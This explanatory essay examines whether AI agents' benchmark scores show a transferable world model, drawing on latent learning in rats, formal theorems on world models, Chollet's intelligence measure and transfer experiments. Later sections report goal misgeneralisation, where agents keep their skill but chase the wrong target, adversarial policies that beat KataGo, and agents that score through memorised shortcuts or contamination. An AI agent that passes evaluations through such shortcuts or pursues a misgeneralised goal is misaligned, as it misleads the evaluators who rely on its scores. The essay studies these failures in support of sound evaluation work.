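# Whether AI agents' benchmark scores show a transferable model of the task

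## What an agent may have learned when it scores well

An AI agent repeatedly observes its environment and acts in it. The environment may be a maze, a video game, a website or a folder of code. Researchers train some agents for a single task. Other agents are language models, which are trained to continue text and act by writing commands. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The score is usually the share of tasks that the agent completed.

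A score of this kind records how often an agent succeeded, but not how. An agent can reach 100% by working out how its environment behaves, or by repeating a memorised series of moves for as long as they keep working. Anyone who wants to use the agent outside the benchmark needs to know which it did.

### The parts of an evaluation

Agents and their tasks are usually described with a few formal terms, which *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) uses to model rats in a maze. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Some states bring a reward. The agent chooses actions by its policy, *π*(*a* | *s*), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A list with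 one move for each square of a maze is a policy, even though it contains nothing about where the moves lead.

Most tasks come in many versions, or instances. Each instance has its own layout, objects or data under given rules, such as a particular maze or a particular bug in a program. Some agents are tested on the instance they practised on and others on a new one. The same score means less if the agent practised on the test instance.

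A language model can act only through additional software, called a harness, which gives it observations, tools and memory and carries out the actions it writes. An agent's benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together. A harness that keeps notes between attempts may turn a failure into a success without any change to the model.

An agent can learn during training or while in use. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, which normally stay fixed once training ends. In use, the model can also learn from its input. For example, when it tries a lever, the result appears in its input, and it takes that result into account in its next action. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the information remains in the input or the harness puts it back.

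A model can fail to use a fact it learned in training, even if it could use the same fact when given it in the input. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, nearly all of them stated in both directions, and held back the reverse statement for 200. The models could recall the forward statements, and they could reverse a statement when it appeared in the input. But they scored close to zero on the held-back reversals when nothing in the input helped. It is as if someone who had learned that Plato taught Aristotle could say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle.

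### Three agents with the same score

A small grid makes the problem concrete.

```
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  G  .  .
S  .  #  .  X
.  .  R  .  .
K  .  #  .  .
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach the goal, X. A wall (#) with two doors divides the grid. The green door (G) is unlocked, and the red door (R) is locked and marked with a visible padlock. A key (K) lies in the bottom left corner. The agent picks it up by stepping on it and can then walk through either door. The actions are up, down, left and right, and an attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 moves.

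Suppose that three agents have practised on this instance.

- The *replayer* always makes the same six moves: up, right four times, down. It ignores what it observes.
- The *colour-follower* walks to whichever door is green, goes through it and heads for the goal.
- The *planner* knows what each action does, including what happens at a locked door with the key and without it. It looks at the grid and works out a route.

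All three agents score 100%. Their moves may even be identical, in which case a recording of their play would not distinguish them either. The table shows what happens when the evaluator changes one thing at a time without letting the agents practise again.

| Change | Replayer | Colour-follower | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing changes | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
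| (b) The start moves to the top left corner | Fails: walks into the wall | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| (c) The doors swap colours; the padlock stays where it was | Reaches the goal | Fails: stops at the locked door, now green | Reaches the goal |
| (d) The usual door is locked as well | Fails: walks into the door | Fails: stops at the door | Reaches the goal: fetches the key first |

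The colour-follower relies on a shortcut, a regularity that works in the tested situation but is not the rule that governs the task. The open door merely happened to be green. The replayer relies on a cruder shortcut. In a language model, a routine like this could come from contamination, which means that the training data included test tasks or their answers.

The replayer passes the colour swap because it does not use the colours, so an evaluator who ran only that test could not tell it apart from the planner. Each of these changes is a transfer test, which puts the agent in a changed situation where it should still succeed if it knows the relevant rules and fail if it relies on a shortcut. But each test targets particular shortcuts, so a pass does not rule out others.

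Moving the start and swapping the colours are surface changes, which alter appearance, names, layout or objects but leave the underlying rules the same. A rule change alters what actions do or what counts as success, as when the key stops opening doors or the task becomes to stand in the top right corner. The planner's knowledge would then be out of date too, and it could be expected to succeed only after being told the new rule or discovering it.

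Locking the usual door is harder to classify because the rules can be correctly described in two ways. If one rule is that locked doors open only to an agent with the key, a second padlock is one more object under the same rules. If the rules are a list of the results of each move from each square, they have changed, because moving right from the square before the green door now has a different result. The test therefore presents something new to an agent that has learned the grid square by square, but not to one that has learned the general rule about locks.

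### Learning and performance in rats

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. In the early twentieth century, many of them assumed that animals learn only when their behaviour is rewarded. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested this assumption in 1930, using a design that H. C. Blodgett had used a year earlier. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of some eighty years of such work, describes the experiment. Three groups of rats ran a maze of T-shaped junctions every day for 17 days. The first group always found food in the goal box. The second never did, and the experimenters just removed these rats when they reached it. The third found the goal box empty for the first ten days and found food there from Day 11 onwards. The experimenters counted the errors the rats made on the way to the goal box.

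The regularly fed rats made the fewest errors over the whole period and the never-fed rats the most. Until Day 11 the rats with the delayed food made as many errors as the never-fed ones. Then their errors fell at once to about the level of the rats that had found food all along. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure, has the two groups level by Day 12, with one run a day, which means that a single feeding was enough. (A teaching sheet, Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, plots running time instead of errors and continues to Day 22.)

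One feeding cannot have taught the rats the whole maze, so they must have learned much of it during the ten days when their behaviour gave little sign of it. This is called latent learning. In "Cognitive maps in rats and men" (1948), Tolman argued that rats form an internal representation of the maze, a cognitive map, whether or not it contains a reward. Lampinen and colleagues recount a related experiment in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, yet went straight to the right place when the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a similar effect in children, from a 1954 experiment by Stevenson. The children, some only three years old, searched through a set of objects for a key to a box. When they were later asked to find other objects that had been irrelevant to the search, they were faster if those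 objects had been there while they looked for the key.

The unfed rats, however, left the maze on reaching the goal box, and getting out may have been a kind of reward. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, which Menezes and colleagues summarise, rats that explored a maze and left it at the empty goal location later learned the rewarded task better than rats that explored for the same length of time and left from anywhere. But the rats that left from anywhere still learned better than rats that had not explored at all, which is hard to attribute to the exit.

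According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reward influences performance rather than learning, because it makes an animal more likely to show what it has learned. Soderstrom and Bjork make much the same distinction. They use "learning" to mean a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports long-term retention and transfer, and "performance" to mean what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. Performance may fluctuate for reasons other than learning.

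The rats had learned more than their performance showed. The worry with benchmark scores is the opposite, that performance can exceed learning, and Soderstrom and Bjork find plenty of evidence for that too. Practising one thing repeatedly in a block usually raises performance on the day, while spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. The replayer is an extreme case, because it performs perfectly but learns almost nothing that carries over.

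Work on language models also uses the phrase "latent learning" in a looser sense. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained models to make their own ungraded answers more likely, then trained them with rewards for correct ones. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than after training with rewards throughout. This finding is about training schedules. The models practised mathematics and were tested on it, without the new goal in a familiar environment that was central to Tolman's experiments.

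### Stored values and world models

The replayer and the colour-follower are easy to detect. A more capable kind of agent stores action values, which estimate how much reward will follow in the long run from taking each action in each state. Many agents trained by trial and error work this way. Such an agent can start from any square it has practised on. If it identifies squares by position, changing the colours doesn't affect it either, so it passes both surface changes in the table.

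The value of an action, in the standard formula that Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out, is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s′*) is the value of the next state and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let the goal pay 1 and let *γ* be 0.9. The route through the green door takes six moves, so the reward arrives after five discounts, and moving up from the start is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Moving down first makes the trip eight moves long and is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The agent therefore goes up.

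An agent can arrive at these numbers in two ways. An agent with a world model stores *P* and *R*, which describe where each action leads and what reward it brings, and computes the values when it has to choose. A world model here means knowledge of how the environment changes under each action, usable for goals other than the one practised. Alternatively, an agent can store the values themselves and correct them by experience. After each move, it adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the state it reached, then shifts the stored value of the previous state part of the way towards that sum. This second agent never needs to know where any action leads, yet it behaves identically to the first on the practised task.

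Two kinds of change to a task can show what an agent has learned. Reward revaluation changes the rewards but not where actions lead, and transition revaluation does the reverse. In both, the experimenter lets the agent discover the change where it occurred, then tests the agent from the original start before it has travelled from there to the changed place.

Suppose the experimenter tests reward revaluation in the grid by removing the goal's reward and putting a reward of 1 in the key's corner. The experimenter places the agent beside the goal and then beside the corner, lets it step into each and observe the reward, and returns it to S. The agent with a world model recalculates the values as 0.9 for down and 0.73 for up, so it goes down. The agent with stored values still has 0.59 for up and 0.48 for down, because its new experience included no moves from S, so it goes up toward the green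 door.

Change (d) becomes a transition revaluation if the experimenter places the agent in front of the green door, lets it find the door locked, and returns it to S. An agent with a world model then calculates that going up is worth only 0.39, because it would have to come back for the key, while going down is still worth 0.48. An agent with stored values has lowered a value for the square in front of the door, but its value for going up from S is still 0.59.

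Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is categorical, not a matter of learning speed. The agent with stored values will learn to choose correctly after enough trips from the start, but it cannot do so on the first trip. Evaluators therefore have to control how much practice they allow after a change, since retraining would hide the difference.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of the test without a maze. Participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they say which of the two first stimuli they prefer.

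### World models in part

An agent can fall somewhere between having a world model and lacking one. In one well-studied case, the agent stores, for each state and action, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. Researchers call this a successor representation. To value an action, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results. When a reward changes, it puts the new reward into the sum and chooses correctly straight away. When a door closes, its expected visits are wrong, and it has to relearn them by travelling. It can therefore pass a test that changes the rewards (reward revaluation) and fail one that changes which states lead to which (transition revaluation). *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) found that people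 also adapt better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

Tolman's latent-learning result shows that rats learn more than stored reward values, but it does not show that they have a full model of what each move does. Food appearing in a familiar maze is a reward revaluation, which an agent can handle without such a model. Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents a successor representation and 50 unrewarded trials in a maze like Tolman's. Once the reward appeared, these agents reached the goal faster than agents that had started without the exploration. To test for a full model, one could block a passage and see whether the rat takes the right detour at once.

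The simulated agents also learned more useful information when their exploration ended at the future goal than when they wandered without a target. What they stored depended on where they had been, so in the key-and-door grid, such an agent would turn towards a reward in the key's corner only if it had visited that corner before.

A world model can also cover only part of the environment. Suppose the planner had never stepped on the key. It would know about walls, movement and padlocks, and would pass the first three rows of the table but fail the last. It would be odd to say it had no world model, but it would not know the whole environment. It might still find out about the key by trying it during the test, if the evaluator allowed enough moves and the agent could learn in context.

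Trained agents show a similar unevenness. Lampinen and colleagues built mazes with 20 objects each and trained agents to walk to 15 of them on request. The agents passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. When later asked for one of those five, they did much worse than on the practised objects, even when they had to reach the practised objects from new starting points. Some of their successes may not have involved memory, since a wandering agent will sometimes come across the object. Putting records of relevant earlier episodes back into the agents' input improved the results significantly, but they stayed far below those for practised goals. The records therefore contained useful information about the five objects that training on experience of the same mazes had not made fully available for a new goal.

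## What theory says good performance implies

An agent with stored values can be perfect at one goal without knowing where any action leads. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, no agent can be good at hundreds of different goals in the same environment without having learned how that environment works. Their proof is a procedure that estimates the probability of each result of each action from the agent's choices alone. (The conference proceedings list the paper under its original title, *General agents need world models*.)

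### An agent that is good at many goals

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full and always makes the same choice in the same situation. The probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) never change, and the agent can reach every state from every other through some sequence of actions. The key-and-door grid would fail the last condition, because an agent that has picked up the key can't return to a state in which it doesn't have the key.

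The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and a goal may also allow alternative sequences. For example, a robot may have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the rooms in the opposite order before returning. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three here.

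The agent is allowed a failure rate *δ*, which means that for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P*, with an error of at most

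|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Here *P* is the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals (larger *n*) or fails less often (smaller *δ*). The term *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is 1/2 and zero when the result always or never happens, so the procedure recovers *P* exactly in those two cases.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

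Suppose the environment contains a sticky door. When the agent stands in front of it (state *s*) and moves right (action *a*), it gets into the doorway (state *s′*) with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is. An evaluator who does not know this number can find it without ever watching the door. The evaluator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- move up first, then try the door ten times and get through at most *k* times
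- move down first, then try the door ten times and get through more than *k* times

Nothing the agent does can improve its odds at the door, so its only real decision is which alternative to attempt, and its first move reveals that decision. The evaluator asks with *k* = 0, then *k* = 1 and so on. The chance of exactly *r* successes in ten tries is the number of ways to pick *r* tries out of ten, times 0.7^*r* × 0.3^(10 − *r*). Adding these up gives the chance of each alternative:

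| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | First move of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Up |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Up |

The agent switches at *k* = 7, and 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate matches the true value exactly only by luck, since any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. Richens and colleagues' algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.65. Each try has two sub-goals, to push the door and to end up on the right side of it, and the first move adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. With *n* = 21 and *δ* = 0, the formula allows an error of 0.145.

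A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. If *δ* is 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. This holds at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the agent might switch at 6, 7 or 8. More tries compensate for this. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 at this door, the evaluator needs goals with 84 tries for a perfect agent and 840 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned the environment accurately if it maintains that success rate on very long goals.

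Repeating the questions for every state, action and result gives the evaluator a complete model of the environment. The agent only has to be good at the goals in those questions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler questions about unbroken runs are enough. Suppose the agent prefers attempting three successes in a row at the door (0.34) to attempting one failure (0.30), but prefers attempting one failure to attempting four successes in a row (0.24). These two choices place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if *δ* is below 0.5, and to agents that cannot see the whole state.

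Richens and colleagues tried a procedure of this kind in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random moves. The average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 after 500 moves with the shallowest goals, and 0.031 after 10,000 moves with the deepest. After 500 moves it stayed near 0.155 however deep the goals were, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was off by about that much. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure worked anyway because they did well on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model built from their moves, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can find a model when there is one. The claim that other kinds of agent must have one too depends on the proof.

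The recovered model can also miss rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring on each try, it will probably not occur in ten tries, so a perfect agent would choose "never" over "at least once" and the estimated probability would be zero. An agent can therefore be good at every goal up to a limited depth without knowing anything about such events.

### Why one benchmark score is not enough

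The evaluator gets information from this procedure by varying the goal. If the evaluator asks only about *k* = 7 and the agent moves up, the evaluator can conclude only that the probability is below about 0.74. An agent that faces only that question could move up every time without knowing anything about doors, much as the replayer makes its six moves.

We can learn even less from goals that the agent must achieve on its next move. To choose well, the agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It will prefer a door that opens 70% of the time to one that opens 20% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any limit on the probabilities even if the agent chooses perfectly for such goals. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice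 is equally good whether the probability of a given result is 0, 1 or anything in between.

A benchmark score does not satisfy the theorem's premise. Most benchmarks set only one goal per instance, such as fixing a particular bug, so they don't show how the agent's choices in that instance change with the goal. The score is also an average, whereas the failure rate *δ* has to hold for each goal. An agent that scores 90% may be fairly good at every kind of goal, or it may be perfect at nine kinds and fail at the tenth. Finally, *δ* compares the agent with the best possible agent, and the evaluator rarely knows how well that agent would do. An evaluation that set many long goals in one environment and reported the success rate on each would come closer to satisfying the premise.

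### Robustness to changes in the environment

Even an agent that satisfies the premise might fail a transfer test, because the theorem is about an environment that never changes. Suppose unlocked doors in some building are always green. An agent with the colour-follower's shortcut can achieve any goal there, and its choices will reveal the correct probability for every move. But it will fail once somebody repaints the doors.

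In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes some facts about a situation and makes one decision, whose value depends on the situation. They model the situation as a network of causes and effects, such as a disease causing a symptom, in which the probability of each variable's value depends on its causes. An experimenter can intervene on any variable, either by fixing its value or by altering it according to a rule, and can also choose between interventions at random. The agent is told which intervention was made but cannot practise afterwards. Its regret is how far the expected value of its decision falls below the best possible.

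Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any of these interventions, its decisions determine the whole network of causes behind the value of the decision, including variables that the agent never observes. The proof again uses switching points, where the agent changes its decision as the experimenter gradually changes the odds between interventions. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to that regret, and weak causal links may be missed. Exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the value varies but never its average, require finely tuned environments.

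Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them to relearn the job, so to keep making good decisions about who is at risk, the doctor has to know what the treatment does to the diseases, what side effects it has and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change.

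An agent in the building with the green doors would have to know that paint doesn't affect locks to cope with every combination of repainting and relocking. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

The premise is demanding, however, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable that matters. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer to reveal a less complete network, so passing a handful of transfer tests would support only part of their conclusion. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the situation itself, such as a diagnosis or a classification. This excludes mazes, games and websites, where each action changes what the agent faces next. Richens and Everitt think the result extends to such tasks, because the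 restriction mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove it.

### Whether agents need a model, and whether they use it

One well-known view in robotics is that intelligent behaviour does not require a world model. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. They had no central store of knowledge and instead ran several processes in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on cognitive science papers, Brooks argued that a robot should use the world as its own model and keep monitoring it with its sensors. A stored description can be wrong or out of date, and an accurate one is hard to learn. Brooks did not necessarily want to abolish all internal representation, though *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical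 Perspective* quotes his later remark that critics often read the paper as calling for this.

The theorem on many goals gives some reason to doubt that sensors are enough. Even an agent that sees the current state perfectly, as Richens and colleagues assume, cannot see how often the sticky door will open in the next ten tries, and it has to choose which alternative to attempt before the first try. The theorem does not rule out a robot that tries the door a hundred times before committing itself, because it is about agents that have to do well from their first move. It also does not conflict with Brooks where reacting to the present is enough, since goals for the very next move do not require knowledge of the probabilities.

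Richens and colleagues also do not claim that the agent must contain a separate model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a single system can learn to predict both what will happen and what to do. The theorem would apply even to a robot built entirely from reflexes, if the reflexes produced good enough choices across the goals. But the robot would still face the difficulty of learning how its environment works, and avoiding that difficulty was one of the main attractions of doing without a model.

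A more serious objection is that a model an evaluator can recover from an agent's behaviour may be no use to the agent. Suppose someone who knows the environment writes a table of the right first move for every question in the procedure. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, so a table covering ten questions about each would have 20,000 entries. An agent that looked up its first move in this table, and otherwise only knew how to walk to each state, would pass. The evaluator could reconstruct all the probabilities from the agent's choices, but the agent could not apply them to a different kind of goal, which is what a world model is for. The LessWrong post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* places such "glorified look-up tables" at the opposite end of a spectrum from agents that model their environment and adapt.

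Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Cifuentes adds that in the partially observed version of the proof, the agent can move at random after its first move. It only has to judge correctly which of two events is more likely.

One reply is that a table can only cover a small set of questions. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so even at moderate depths no table could hold an answer for each. An agent that did well across the whole class would have to work out its answers from something more compact, most obviously knowledge of the probabilities. This seems right, but it relies on competence across the whole class, and both the proof and a typical benchmark require competence on far fewer goals.

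Richens and colleagues also address the objection that one can read a model into any behaviour. Economists can describe a decision-maker as if it were maximising some value according to some beliefs, and such a description may fit even an agent that moves at random. The "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) has a similar weakness, because its "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. People nevertheless often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of the system. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover have to match the actual environment within a known error, which a constant policy could not achieve across their goals. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular agent uses what it has learned, including experiments that look for implicit models by questioning agents or examining their internal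 workings.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes a different objection to treating scores as evidence of generalisation. He argues that a developer can produce almost any level of skill without generalisation, either by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by providing enough practice (experience). In the key-and-door grid, an agent would score 100% if a programmer wrote the solution into it, or if it practised on every layout that will appear in the test.

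Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar priors and have similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. His formal measure averages over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope. Schematically, a system's result on one task is

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

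Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what practice has prepared the system for. If the system has practised on all the test layouts, the difficulty is zero and it gets no credit for a perfect score. The formula counts only priors that help with the task, so an agent solving a maze is not penalised for knowing French.

These quantities are hard to compute. Chollet expresses them in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can prove that a program is the shortest, because no method can always tell whether a shorter candidate will ever finish running, so evaluators have to approximate. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that there are different ways to quantify the terms. For a language model, an evaluator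 would also have to know how much of the training data was relevant to the task, and contamination gives the model more relevant experience than is apparent. In practice, evaluators can keep priors and experience roughly equal and compare how quickly systems learn. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's view by putting agents into unfamiliar games.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts efficient learning as a sign of it.

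For judging benchmark scores, the bigger difficulty is that an agent can have a world model without learning efficiently. Suppose a programmer gives the planner the rules of the grid. The planner then has a complete world model and passes all the earlier tests, but it has acquired no skill. Chollet could correctly reply that the programmer did the generalising, and such a planner might be useless in a different game. Still, somebody who needs an agent only for grids of this kind would have good reason to trust it. How efficiently an agent learns matters most when its future tasks will follow rules that neither it nor its developers have seen.

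## Changing the environment after training

To test transfer, an experimenter fixes a trained agent's weights, changes the environment and compares the agent's score there with its score in the unchanged environment. Most agents tested this way learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Many play video games and see only the screen image.

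### Altered Breakout

In an early test, *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of agent on Breakout, the Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. One used A3C, a leading method at the time, which learns a policy without a separate model of the game. The other, the paper's own Schema Network, learned small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and then used those rules to search for actions that would lead to a reward.

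After training on ordinary layouts, both agents played four altered versions in which objects still moved the same way. The A3C scores below come from a variant that received information about the objects as well as the image.

| Version | A3C | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Breakout | Not measured | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 8.0 | 35.2 |
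| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network cannot have been repeating a memorised series of moves, because those moves would not have steered the ball around a wall. The evidence about A3C is weaker because Kansky and colleagues did not measure its score on ordinary Breakout, so we don't know how far its score fell. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames and may never have played well.

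In a further test, both kinds of agent first trained until they stopped improving. During training, the bricks were in random positions, and six colours added a point while two subtracted one. Kansky and colleagues then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned what the colours meant should have aimed for the good side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, and A3C averaged 1.6 with the object information and −3.8 without it. But the scores varied by four to eight points from game to game, so these differences are less clear than those in the table.

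### New levels of the same game

Changing a game by hand produces only a few test instances. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) instead introduced CoinRun, a game whose levels come from a generator. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. Each agent trained on a fixed number of levels and then played new ones from the same generator. The difference between its scores on the two sets is the generalisation gap.

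The table gives the percentage of levels that two networks completed, one with three image-processing layers and the other a deeper design called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
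| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both agents were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. As the number of training levels grew, the small network's score on new levels rose and its training score fell, presumably because it could no longer fit each level separately. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to close the gap between the two scores, so the amount of training an agent needs depends on its design as well as on the game. In a second game, which used random mazes, the deeper network with added memory completed 92% of its 1,000 training mazes and 68% of new ones. It needed about 128,000 training mazes to close the gap.

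Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap without adding levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. This may be because a fixed series of moves stops working when a random action interrupts it. But they also cite maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which agents often memorised their levels despite random starts and randomly repeated actions.

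An agent can have a small gap and still generalise badly, so the score on new levels matters as well as the gap. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the method to a collection of generated games called Procgen and recommended 500 training levels. Agents overfitted heavily in most of the games, and in some the gap was small only because they also did badly on the training levels.

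If an agent scores 98% on levels it has never seen, it cannot be recalling solutions to individual levels. The replayer from the key-and-door grid would fail on unseen levels, but the colour-follower would pass if the generator always painted the open door green, because the same pattern would hold in the new levels.

### When the skill transfers but the goal does not

In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles on their way to the end of the level, but they tended to go past the coin. Another agent was trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored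 it and went to the corner.

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it was trained with cheese always in the same corner and still goes to that corner after the cheese is moved. It keeps its skill in the new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Training gave it no reason to prefer the cheese, because going to the corner had always earned the same reward. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent does not have to represent the corner as something to reach.

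The score alone can conceal the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's score therefore doesn't show that it was looking for the coin, since its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

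Goal misgeneralisation can also make an agent with an accurate world model fail a transfer test. The agent could know exactly where each move leads and still go to the wrong place because it learned the wrong goal. An experimenter could check for this with reward revaluation, as in the key-and-door grid.

Superhuman Go programs also fail despite their knowledge of the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, while keeping KataGo's weights fixed. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it played poorly enough for human amateurs to beat it. It led KataGo to misjudge large, roughly circular groups of stones until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned the method and beat strong programs without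 a computer's help.

Only the opponent's style of play had changed; the rules and the board were the same. KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so it had a model of what moves do. The failure was in its learned judgement of which positions were good, which was accurate in the kinds of game it had practised but wrong in positions that ordinary opponents rarely produced. Its record against those opponents therefore showed great skill, but not that its judgement was accurate in every legal position.

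### Making the game easier

If an agent fails after a change, the new version may just be harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by altering values in Atari games' memory during play, either to make the games easier or to change only their appearance. The agents were trained for 200 million frames, a thousand times as many as Kansky and colleagues' A3C agent. Human players mostly did better on the altered games, which suggests that the changes did not make the games harder in general.

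The table shows scores for two of the agents in the original game and after the change. PPO is a common training method. IMPALA here is a method that trains on many copies of a game at once, used with the deeper network of the same name.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
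| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all the bricks are red | 413, up from 391 | 247, down from 303 |

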